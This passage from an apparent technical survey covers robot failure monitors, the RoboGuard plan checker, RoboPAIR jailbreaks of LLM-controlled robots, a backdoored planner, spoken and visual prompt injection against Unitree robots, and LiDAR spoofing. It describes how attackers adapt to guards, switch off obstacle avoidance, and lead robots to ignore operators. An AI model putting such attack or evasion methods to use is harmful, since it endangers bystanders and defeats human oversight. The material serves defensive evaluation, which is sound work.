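The bound applies to false alarms on runs like those in the calibration set, not to missed failures. A detector that gave each run a random score would also satisfy it, but would catch only about 5% of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a similar bound on missed failures would require examples of failures, which their method deliberately avoids using.

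Detection rates therefore have to be measured in tests. Huang and colleagues tested the detector on two tasks in simulation and two on a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical research robot, with synthetic tissue. The policies were learned from demonstrations but were not VLA models. With a camera at the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones. On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene and a threshold set by the same rule, the method caught only 46.2% of failed runs and raised no false alarms.

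SAFE applies the same idea to the scores over a whole run. It averages the scores from successful runs at each moment and adds a margin to set a threshold that changes over time. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − *α*. This again assumes that the new run resembles the old ones, which may not hold when SAFE is calibrated on familiar tasks and then monitors new ones. In three of the five test settings, SAFE raised more false alarms than the target allowed.

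### How many alarms are real

An operator who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is really failing. That depends on how often the robot fails in the first place. If a share *p* of runs fail, the detector catches a share *d* of the failures, and a share *f* of successful runs cause false alarms, then the share of alarms that are real is

*d*·*p* / (*d*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

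Take a detector with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, and 1,000 runs of the robot:

| | 10% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 100 | 10 |
| Failures detected | 80 | 8 |
| Successful runs | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 64% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. On the more reliable robot, though, six out of seven alarms are false, and an operator may soon start to ignore them.

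As a robot improves, a smaller share of its alarms will therefore be real unless the threshold also rises. For half the alarms to be real when 1% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.8%. Under the conformal rule, that requires at least 123 successful calibration runs, and the detector would probably miss more failures at the higher threshold.

### Other signs of failure

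SAFE needs access to the policy model's internals and failed runs to train on. Other monitors avoid one or both requirements by using different signals.

Many learned policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel, one of the monitors that Römer and colleagues used for comparison, measures how much the overlapping parts disagree. A policy whose plans keep changing is probably failing or about to fail. The monitor has to sample many possible plans at each step. Even ten samples made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower in the SAFE team's tests, and the original method used 256. Sentinel's accuracy also varied widely. On new LIBERO-10 tasks, it reached 85.3 with π0-FAST, the best result of any method, but 47.9 with π0, slightly worse than guessing.

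Disagreement between plans is also an imperfect sign of failure. A robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may hesitate briefly and then succeed. Conversely, a robot can stick to one plan and make no progress. Sentinel therefore adds a second check, which uses a vision-language model to assess from camera images whether the task is progressing.

Römer and colleagues built FIPER, a monitor that measures how unfamiliar a robot's observations are and how uncertain its actions are. To detect unfamiliar observations, it uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful runs. Their outputs tend to diverge on unfamiliar images. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of possible plans and computes their entropy, which is higher when the plans are scattered than when they cluster around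 a few options. It raises an alarm only when both measures exceed their thresholds over a short time window.

Requiring both signals prevents alarms in many unfamiliar scenes that the robot can handle. In three simulated and two physical tasks, FIPER detected 91% of failures, but it also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. These main results used a threshold that the conformal bound does not cover. With a threshold that it does cover, detection fell to 72% and false alarms to 16%. That false-alarm rate is still above the team's targets of 1–10%, perhaps because many of the successful test runs took place in deliberately altered scenes.

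ReAP (Liu, Qing and colleagues, *REAP*, 2026) estimates the result of a movement before the robot makes it. One network learns from successful and failed runs to score the risk in the current camera image. A second part predicts a compressed form of the image that would follow the proposed movements, and the same network scores this prediction. Either score can trigger the alarm. In the fumbled grasp, the score for the predicted image would ideally trigger it before the gripper closed on air.

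On OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, ReAP had a balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of failed and successful runs it classified correctly) of 77%, against 69% for SAFE. ReAP also raised its alarm earlier in failed runs, on average a third of the way through, compared with almost two-thirds for SAFE. On π0, the two methods were about equal in balanced accuracy and alarm timing. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy on OpenVLA, 81%, but its alarms came very late.

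| Monitor | Signal | Needs failed runs for training | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The model's internal features | Yes | New tasks on real robots |
| Sentinel | Disagreement between successive plans, plus a check of progress | No | Slow with large models |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations together with uncertain actions | No | False alarms at its most sensitive setting |
| ReAP | Risk in the current image and in a predicted one | Yes | Wrong predictions |
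| Surgical monitor | Whether the image changes as the robot's commands should change it | No | Camera position |

### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

A threshold set using tidy laboratory runs may be wrong for a cluttered warehouse. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to reduce this problem by adding altered runs to SAFE's training and calibration data. They put distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction without changing the task, let the VLA model try again, and recorded whether it succeeded.

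They then tested the detector on a Franka arm under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The altered runs raised the ROC-AUC from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST and from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0. These values are not comparable with those in the SAFE paper because the team calculated them from a limited range of thresholds. In simulation, altering both the scene and the wording helped more than altering only one.

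Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. With π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, both below the 0.73 scored by a trivial detector that predicted failure every time. The trivial detector scored so high because about 58% of those runs failed, a figure inferred from its F1 score. It would be worthless in practice, but the comparison shows that the altered runs improved a detector that still missed many failures with π0. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST beat the trivial detector by 0.81 to 0.77.

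Altered runs can be easy to produce, especially in simulation. Training the detector on simulated runs and calibrating it on a smaller number of real ones worked better than using the small real set for both. But Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee. The detector can also still miss failures under changes that the altered runs did not include.

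### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm helps little if it comes too late to save the task. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulation, where they could store a robot's exact state, return to it and try a different response. They did this 128,340 times with two VLA models.

One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 66 runs on a set of altered tasks. Only 14 of these runs had a moment from which the model would still have succeeded at least half the time if left to continue. The team also wrote a short recovery routine in which the arm pauses, sometimes lowers and opens its gripper, and then retreats before the model resumes. With this routine as a second option, the number rose to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response reached that success rate from any moment the team tested. Whether a robot can still be rescued therefore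 depends partly on which recovery methods are available. The routine also worsened the results of a deliberately weakened version of the model.

The team then worked out when it pays to stop the robot and start again. They set the cost of a typical successful run at a tenth of the cost of a reset. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has stopped moving for too long. For 1,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT with this monitor, the sum is roughly as follows:

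- About 137 runs fail, and the monitor catches 121 of them.
- Each caught failure saves 87 steps of pointless effort, worth 0.09 resets, so the total saving is about 11 resets.
- Each false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start over on a task it would have finished.
- The saving therefore pays for about 9 false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1%.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which used 78 resets. The owner would have done better to ignore the monitor. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs, depending on the model and when the false alarms occurred.

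A monitor modelled on SAFE did worse. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks the monitor had not seen. It ranked failed runs above successful ones quite well, so much of the problem was that the threshold did not carry over to new tasks. On weakened models that failed more often, the monitor did save costs in three of six tests, as expected from the base-rate arithmetic.

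These results depend on how much harm a failure does. Every failed run in the simulation reached its time limit, so stopping early saved only time. If a failure could damage a patient's tissue or drop a crate on someone's foot, preventing one might justify hundreds of needless resets. The study is a good reason to do this calculation before installing a detector, but a weaker reason to go without one where people could get hurt.

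### Accidents and deliberate attacks

The robots in these experiments failed by accident or because researchers staged a fault. The detection rates above therefore do not measure how well the monitor would work against an attacker who knows about it and tries to avoid it.

Some of the staged faults resemble the effects of tampering. In the surgical study, Huang and colleagues froze the camera picture on old frames in some runs and changed the distance and direction of the instrument's commanded movements in others. The wrist-camera detector caught 9 of 10 runs with the frozen picture and all 20 with the altered movements, so it might well catch similar crude interference. But the team did not design those faults to keep the failure score low, as a capable attacker would try to do. The detector also caught 98.7% of the staged failures but 87.8% of those that arose naturally, so staged faults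 may be easier to detect even when there is no attacker.

SAFE has a weakness against attackers because its input comes from the network they are trying to mislead. A printed patch that misleads a VLA model also changes the model's internal features. The failure score might rise because the features look abnormal, or it might stay low because SAFE was not trained on patches. Only a test with patches designed to mislead both the model and the detector would show how much protection SAFE offers against such attacks.

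SAFE could miss an attack made through the robot's instructions. Its training labels count a run as a success if the robot completed the task it was given, so if an attacker gets the robot to carry out a harmful instruction and it does so competently, the run will look like a success.

An attacker could also try to trigger false alarms. The conformal bound holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs, and an attacker who can alter the scene can make them differ. Repeated false alarms would stop the robot's work or lead its operators to ignore the monitor.

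If nobody has tested a detector against deliberate attacks, its detection rate against them is unknown, so an owner should not count on it in a security plan. The written limits on speed and distance should stay in force alongside the detector.

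## RoboGuard: blocking unsafe plans from language models

SAFE could miss a robot that is competently carrying out a harmful order. To stop the robot, a guard has to check what it is about to do. This is easiest when a large language model does the planning, because such planners usually write a list of commands, such as "go to the loading dock" and "inspect the pallet", before the robot moves. RoboGuard compares this list with safety rules and rejects plans that break them.

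### Three systems jailbroken by RoboPAIR

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested RoboPAIR on three systems: Dolphins, a self-driving language model from Nvidia; a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner; and the Unitree Go2, a robot dog sold to the public that apparently ran GPT-3.5. The study used seven harmful tasks for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts on each system succeeded.

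| System | Direct request | Hand-written jailbreak | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 33 | 35 |
| Jackal | 1 | 30 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 31 | 35 |

An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan, which no car followed, while an attack on the Go2 succeeded only if the robot physically performed the action. RoboPAIR could refine its prompt up to ten times per attempt, but the fixed, hand-written jailbreak did almost as well, so exploiting the weakness did not require a clever search.

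These language models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But better refusals would not fully solve the problem, because whether a robot's action is harmful depends on its surroundings. As Robey and colleagues point out, walking forward is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous with a person in the way. A model can also refuse in words and still output the harmful commands, according to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026). A filter that checks only the conversation can therefore miss a dangerous action.

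### From general rules to constraints

Members of the same team then built a defence called RoboGuard (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*). Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's commands and a few rules in plain English. The three rules in the main experiments were to respect privacy, not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

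While the robot works, its mapping software keeps a simplified map of the scene. The map lists regions the robot can drive to, objects (such as people, doors and tools), and the connections between them.

In the first stage, a separate language model reads the rules, the commands and the map. It never sees the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request cannot influence it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, the notation used earlier for the warehouse robot's speed rule. If a person is standing in region 21, for example, it may write

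G(¬goto(region 21))

which means "never go to region 21". RoboGuard then joins the constraints for all *n* rules into one formula:

*φ*(safe) = *φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂ ∧ … ∧ *φ*ₙ

where ∧ means "and".

The second stage is an ordinary algorithm without a language model. It turns the formula into a state machine, runs the planned commands through it one at a time, and accepts the plan if the machine ends in a permitted state. The published algorithm returns either the whole plan or, if the plan fails, only the safety constraints, so one forbidden step can lose an otherwise useful plan unless the planner tries again. This is simpler than Ravichandran and colleagues' description of the stage as following the user's plan as closely as safety allows.

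### An order to block an emergency exit

Suppose somebody jailbreaks the warehouse robot's planner and orders it to block the emergency exit. The planner proposes driving to aisle 3 and then to the exit. RoboGuard's language model knows nothing of the order, but it finds an exit on the map and writes

G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit))

This means that whenever the robot goes to the exit, a later step in the plan must be a different action. Ravichandran and colleagues show a constraint of the same form for a doorway. The state machine for the exit constraint needs two states, "clear" and "at exit", and a plan may end only in "clear". The table compares the harmful plan with a harmless one, in which the robot checks the exit and returns.

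| Step | Harmful plan | State | Harmless plan | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to aisle 3 | Clear | Go to aisle 3 | Clear |
| 2 | Go to exit | At exit | Go to exit | At exit |
| 3 | None | At exit | Go to aisle 3 | Clear |
| Result | | Rejected | | Accepted |

The result is the same whatever story the user told the planner.

Read literally, however, this constraint requires only that a different command follows. A plan to drive to the exit and then report the robot's arrival would pass, even though it would leave the robot in the doorway. F also sets no deadline. A safer constraint would track the robot's position and limit how long it may stay in the doorway.

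### Results with and without the guard

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation with a GPT-4o planner. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and tried each version in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor scenes, for 210 tests per attack. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
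| Hand-written jailbreak | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, given the guard's decisions | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, plus the map | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same, plus the guard's constraints | Not applicable | 3.8% |
| The same, plus both | Not applicable | 5.2% |

An attacker who could see everything rarely succeeded, though about twice as often as one who saw only the guard's decisions. These attackers had only five rounds to refine each prompt, so one with more rounds might do better. They could change the request but not the map.

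On a real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. If the attempts were independent, the result with RoboGuard would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

The robot completed all the harmless tasks with the guard on, both in simulation and in the physical test. But these tasks, which included inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a lost computer, were unlikely to conflict with the rules. In the published examples, RoboGuard's constraints forbid the robot to inspect a hammer or a drill, or to enter a region where a person is standing. A user who asked the robot to find a hammer or take a parcel to a colleague might therefore be refused. The harmless tasks in the main experiments included no such requests.

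RoboPAIR's success rate in the office-building scenes rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the language model had to write its constraints without first reasoning step by step.

Each check took one query and about 4,330 tokens, while attackers who adapted to the guard used 15 queries and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues see this difference as an extra burden on attackers. The comparison slightly favours the guard, because an attacker can reuse a jailbreak that works, whereas the owner uses tokens on every check.

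### A less favourable independent test

RoboGuard did much worse in an independent comparison of six guards. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot 300 harmless instructions and 300 harmful ones, with hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They disguised the harmful instructions with five kinds of jailbreak. The table shows how often the robot caused the intended harm with each of two planners, and how often each guard blocked a harmless instruction when the planner was DeepSeek-V3.2. For the two trained classifiers, the table gives results for the versions that read only the request's text.

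| Guard | How it decides | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | 41.9% | |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| RoboGuard | Constraints from rules and a map | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, before each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
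| RoboSafe | Conditions written by a language model, before each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |
| MADRA | Debate between language models | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |

RoboGuard roughly halved the harm in tests with a household robot, whereas it prevented nearly all of it in its developers' tests with a Jackal robot. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The Jackal could only drive, look and answer questions, so a few constraints on places and objects covered most of what it could do. The household robot had 17 skills and many more ways to cause harm.

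Wang and colleagues also report that 82% of attacks bypassed RoboGuard with the GPT-4o planner. They define a bypass as a run in which the guard never intervened. This is hard to reconcile with the 24-percentage-point fall in harm they report, because if RoboGuard had intervened in only 18% of runs, it could have prevented harm in at most 18% of them. The 82% may include runs in which RoboGuard rejected the first plan and then accepted a safer one, since Wang and colleagues credit replanning for the low rate of harm. The harm figures are therefore a better guide to how well RoboGuard worked.

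RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but with GPT-4o it blocked 91% of harmless instructions, which makes the robot practically useless. Llama Guard 3 Vision did about as well as RoboGuard or slightly better on both measures in the table, and it was much faster. Llama Guard did worse when it was also shown the camera image. With GPT-4o, it missed 54% of attacks, up from 40% when it read only the request, perhaps because an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous request look harmless.

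RoboGuard's own processing took an average of 7.6 seconds per harmless task with the GPT-4o planner. *GARV* found that the logical check takes less than a millisecond, so nearly all of that time goes to the language model. RoboGuard made harmless tasks take 2.8 times as long with GPT-4o and 15 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2. The robot can wait for the verdict before it moves, but a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than ten metres in 7.6 seconds, so the map the constraints are based on may already be out of date.

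### Maps, rules, steps and motors

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage never approves a plan that violates the constraints. The proof does not show that the constraints are right, or that the robot will follow the plan.

The quality of RoboGuard's constraints is limited by the quality of the robot's map. In one physical test, a user ordered the Jackal to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected somebody, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the collision. RoboGuard would not have added that constraint if the detector had missed the person.

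An attack could also reach RoboGuard's own language model through the map. That model never sees the user's request, but it reads the map, and the robot's inspection command can add a vision-language model's findings to the map. Instructions on signs, a threat described in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), might reach RoboGuard's model that way. The attackers in the RoboGuard experiments did not try this.

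A newer system, CORE, does not need a map in advance. According to *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model derives the safety rules from camera images, and control barrier functions then keep the robot out of unsafe areas. This approach suits unfamiliar buildings, but it makes the guard depend even more directly on the camera.

Because its three rules are short, RoboGuard also relies heavily on the language model's judgement. The attacks that got past it succeeded because the model wrote unsuitable constraints or missed one, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Engineers have to adapt the rules to the robot's job, too. For a disaster-response robot that had to approach victims, the team replaced the rules on privacy and harm with one against obstructing first responders. RoboPAIR attacks on that robot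 succeeded 2.5% of the time with the guard and 97.5% without it.

Dividing a plan into steps hides some dangers. G(¬goto(region 21)) forbids region 21 as a destination, but the robot's navigation software chooses the route, which could still pass through that region. Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives the example of a robot that throws away a cardboard box after putting somebody's medication in it. PROTEA, a guard from Binghamton University, checks each step in the context of the earlier ones. One of its developers calls it "reasonably accurate", a description too vague to show how many dangerous plans it would miss.

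The Binghamton team also showed why a plan needs checking even when the user is honest. They hid a backdoor in a planner that made the robot cut a plastic model hand instead of an apple when a request contained a trigger word. A guard that examines the plan could catch this regardless of what corrupted the planner, provided that the guard's rules cover cutting and its own language model has no backdoor.

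RoboGuard works only if the motors follow the approved plan. Like ROSMonitoring, it therefore needs SROS2 or a similar defence to keep an intruder from bypassing it. The language model that writes the plans must also have no command that switches off other protections, such as obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues found that a jailbreak could turn off obstacle avoidance on the Go2, after which the robot dog would walk into whatever was in front of it.

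### Why a VLA model offers no plan to check

A VLA model that controls a robot directly outputs a series of small movements, a fraction of a second apart, rather than commands such as "go to the exit". One movement might shift the hand two centimetres to the left with the gripper closed. RoboGuard's constraints refer to named commands, places and objects, none of which appear in this output. The same movement could be part of handing somebody a knife or of stabbing them, so it doesn't show on its own whether the action is safe.

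If a guard waited until the movements revealed the robot's purpose, much of the action would already be over. A guard that takes several seconds to reason about a scene would also be far too slow for a model that produces ten movements a second, which leaves a tenth of a second for each check.

Engineers can check the instruction before it reaches the VLA model, as Llama Guard 3 Vision does for other planners. This stops openly harmful requests, but Feng and colleagues warn that an instruction without harmful language can still lead to dangerous movements. Engineers can also have a language model divide the task into short instructions, such as "pick up the cup", and pass them to the VLA model one by one. RoboGuard could then check the instructions, but not how the VLA model carries them out.

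Written limits on speed, force and distance still apply, but a slow, gentle movement can serve a harmful purpose without breaking them. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes another approach, Concept Enhancement Engineering, which shifts a model's internal representations towards safe concepts and so does not need a written plan. Researchers would still have to show that it works on models that output movements directly.

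### Attacks through speech and vision in 2025 and 2026

Later demonstrations took over the robot itself, rather than only getting its planner to accept a harmful task. *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, described how they gained root access to Unitree robots by giving malicious instructions to the robots' AI agent. The agent evidently had access to far more of the computer than it needed for conversation, so a guard like RoboGuard is safer on a separate computer. Hills's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that researchers in Shanghai took over a humanoid by voice the same month and spread the takeover to robots nearby.

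At Black Hat USA in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively using only what its microphone and camera picked up. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, writes that the team did not break into the controller, steal passwords or change the firmware. The dog used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models, which treated sounds and images from the surroundings as commands rather than only as information. The report shows that the attack is possible, but gives no success rates to show how reliable it is.

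BT6 divides the failures into three kinds, and a guard like RoboGuard would help with them to different degrees:

- An outside instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety requirements. The guard can block this if its rules cover the movement and the robot writes a plan first.
- The attacker displaces the operator as the source of commands. The guard would still reject plans that break its rules, but the attacker could use the robot for anything the rules allow.
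- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later orders because of something it heard or saw before. RoboGuard's three rules would not help much, since none of them requires the robot to obey its operator.

If a robot may ignore a spoken "stop", its operator needs a stop button that acts on the motors without going through the language model.

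## LiDAR spoofing and the sensors built to resist it

Speed rules, fallback controllers and RoboGuard's map all depend on the robot's sensor data. LiDAR is a weak point because anybody with a suitable laser can feed it false echoes. Most published tests involve cars, but many robots measure distance the same way.

### From a pulse of light to a point

If the echo of a LiDAR's laser pulse returns after a time *t*, the object is at a distance

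*d* = *c*·*t*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The formula divides by 2 because the light travels to the object and back. An echo after 20 nanoseconds means that the object is 3 metres away.

If the sensor instead accepts a false pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds later, the measured distance grows by 0.3 × 67 / 2, or about 10 metres. A person standing 3 metres in front of the warehouse robot would appear to be 13 metres away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) points out that light arriving while the receiver is open looks the same as a genuine echo.

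The LiDAR repeats this measurement in many directions and collects the results in a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. In a self-driving car, a neural network called an object detector then searches the cloud for cars and people.

An attacker can add false objects or hide real ones. A false wall makes a vehicle brake unnecessarily, while a hidden pedestrian can lead to a collision. Adding an object is harder than hiding one, because the false points have to form a plausible shape, which requires knowing when the sensor will fire. An attacker can hide an object just by scattering its points.

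Early LiDAR spoofing attacks were weak. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first tried simple spoofing on Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, but never made it detect an obstacle. A real car returned many more points than the spoofed signals, over a much wider angle. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), researchers had already proposed overlapping sensors, a narrower receiving angle and randomised pulses as defences in 2017.

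### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Some newer LiDARs randomise their pulses. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDAR models, three older and six newer, with maximum ranges from 9 to 300 metres.

Five of the newer models randomly vary the time between pulses, so an attacker who has to guess when the next pulse will come will misplace the false point. If the sensor fires 67 nanoseconds earlier than expected, for example, the point lands 10 metres too far away.

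The sixth, the Hesai XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends a pair of pulses for each measurement and apparently accepts an echo only if the gap between the two is right, though Hesai has not published the details. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, so they had little reason to make the features withstand a deliberate attack.

On the older Velodyne VLP-16, the team added more than 6,000 false points in shapes of its choice, including a car and a person. Imitating a nearby car takes only about 2,000 points. The VLP-16 was the only LiDAR on which the team could reproduce a chosen shape. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. On the newer models, the team could add points, over 19,000 in one case, but could not arrange them into shapes.

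Badly placed points can still make a detector report a car. Sato and colleagues simulated this with a false car up to 14 metres ahead and counted the attack as a success if the detector reported any object overlapping the false car's position. The table gives the success rates for one detector, PointPillars, after training on five driving datasets. The last column averages over the timing patterns of the five newer LiDARs.

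| Training data | Regular timing | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The value of a sensor feature therefore depends on the software that processes the sensor's data. The detectors trained on Lyft and nuScenes data recognise a car from as few as ten points, so they also react to a few stray ones. Fingerprinting as strong as the XT32's lets about 100 points through, and it reduced the attack success rate by only 3% on average.

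Sato and colleagues recommend as much randomness as possible, but their figures only partly support this. With the detector trained on KITTI, the attack never succeeded against one LiDAR's moderate variation, but it succeeded 60% of the time against the largest variation in the study. Some of those successes may be chance overlaps, because the criterion for success was loose.

### Hiding a car

Randomising when the sensor fires gives less protection against attacks that hide objects, because an attacker who floods the receiver with pulses doesn't need to predict the timing. In a physical test of this attack, five real cars disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

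To find out whether this would cause crashes, the team simulated Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a collision, depending on how far away the car was when the attack began.

| LiDAR | Protection | Points removed | Collisions, from 15 m | Collisions, from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78% | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers at once | 72% | 9 | 10 |
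| Helios | Random timing | 25% | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The Helios lost a smaller share of its points mainly because it has an unusually tall field of view. In the middle of that field, where cars and people appear, it lost about as many points as the others. When the attack began 10 metres away, only one of the 40 runs ended in a collision, presumably because Apollo was already braking.

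Fingerprinting worked well against attacks that remove real objects, although it had barely helped against false ones. About 100 false points can be enough to fake a car, but removing 100 points from a real car leaves most of it visible. The choice of training data also affects the two attacks in opposite ways, since a detector that learns to recognise a car from ten points is hard to blind but easy to deceive with a false object.

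A stronger fingerprint would need more pulses per measurement, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Dividing that power among *N* pulses reduces the LiDAR's range to roughly 1/√*N* of the original. With four pulses instead of one, a sensor that reached 120 metres would reach about 60.

### Attacks at driving speed

An attack designed for the XT32 ended its perfect record. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a fingerprinting sensor has to tolerate small timing errors, so if false pulses arrive densely enough, some will match the fingerprint by chance. In stationary tests, their adapted attack removed 96% of the points in the target area on the XT32 and all of them on another fingerprinting LiDAR, the Hesai AT128. The earlier attack had removed at most 20% on either. A third fingerprinting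 model, the Livox Mid-360, was vulnerable even to the earlier attack.

The team then tested the attack on moving cars on a private road. A person stood beside the lane while a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h. The attack came from the roadside, starting about 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed the person at 60 km/h. The "no attack" figures were calculated from the published detection rates. The Livox Horizon has random timing and the AT128 has fingerprinting.

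| Distance to the person | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. On the Horizon, the attack hid the person until it was almost too late to stop.

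The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the attack clearly worked. At 20–30 metres, the detector missed the person about half the time with or without an attack, so the 50% "success rate" at that distance cannot be used to judge the fingerprint. The team blames the weaker close-range results on gaps in its equipment's reception and expects an attacker could fix this.

A person drove the car in these tests. The team also tested self-driving software, Autoware, on a small vehicle with an older LiDAR, the VLP-32c. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall. Together, the two experiments make a crash at speed plausible, but neither showed a self-driving vehicle with a protected LiDAR crashing.

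### New sensor designs

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip meant to resist such adapted attacks. The chip chooses random parameters for every shot, and its designers assume that the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters. This is a sounder basis than an undocumented pulse gap, which stops being secret once somebody measures it. The chip still needs testing in a complete sensor on a moving vehicle, against attackers who have studied it.

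Another approach is to recover the scene during an attack. Flooding turns the point cloud into near-random noise, and according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the points retain too little structure to rebuild the scene. The paper instead proposes using the full waveform, the record of how much light arrived at each moment, which an ordinary LiDAR reduces to a few points. That record may still contain a real echo even if the sensor would have picked a false pulse.

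Both approaches concern light, but *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigated electromagnetic interference, which can disturb a LiDAR's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. A fingerprint in the laser pulses would not protect the monitoring sensors or the steering parts, so this kind of attack calls for shielding or for checks outside the LiDAR.

### Shadows, density and persistence

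Software can also check whether a point cloud makes physical sense. A real car a few metres ahead should return about 2,000 points, and there should be no points behind it because it blocks the laser. A "car" at that distance with only 200 points is suspicious unless something in front of it hides part of it. CARLO, a defence from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), looks for false cars by checking for these violations of occlusion and density.

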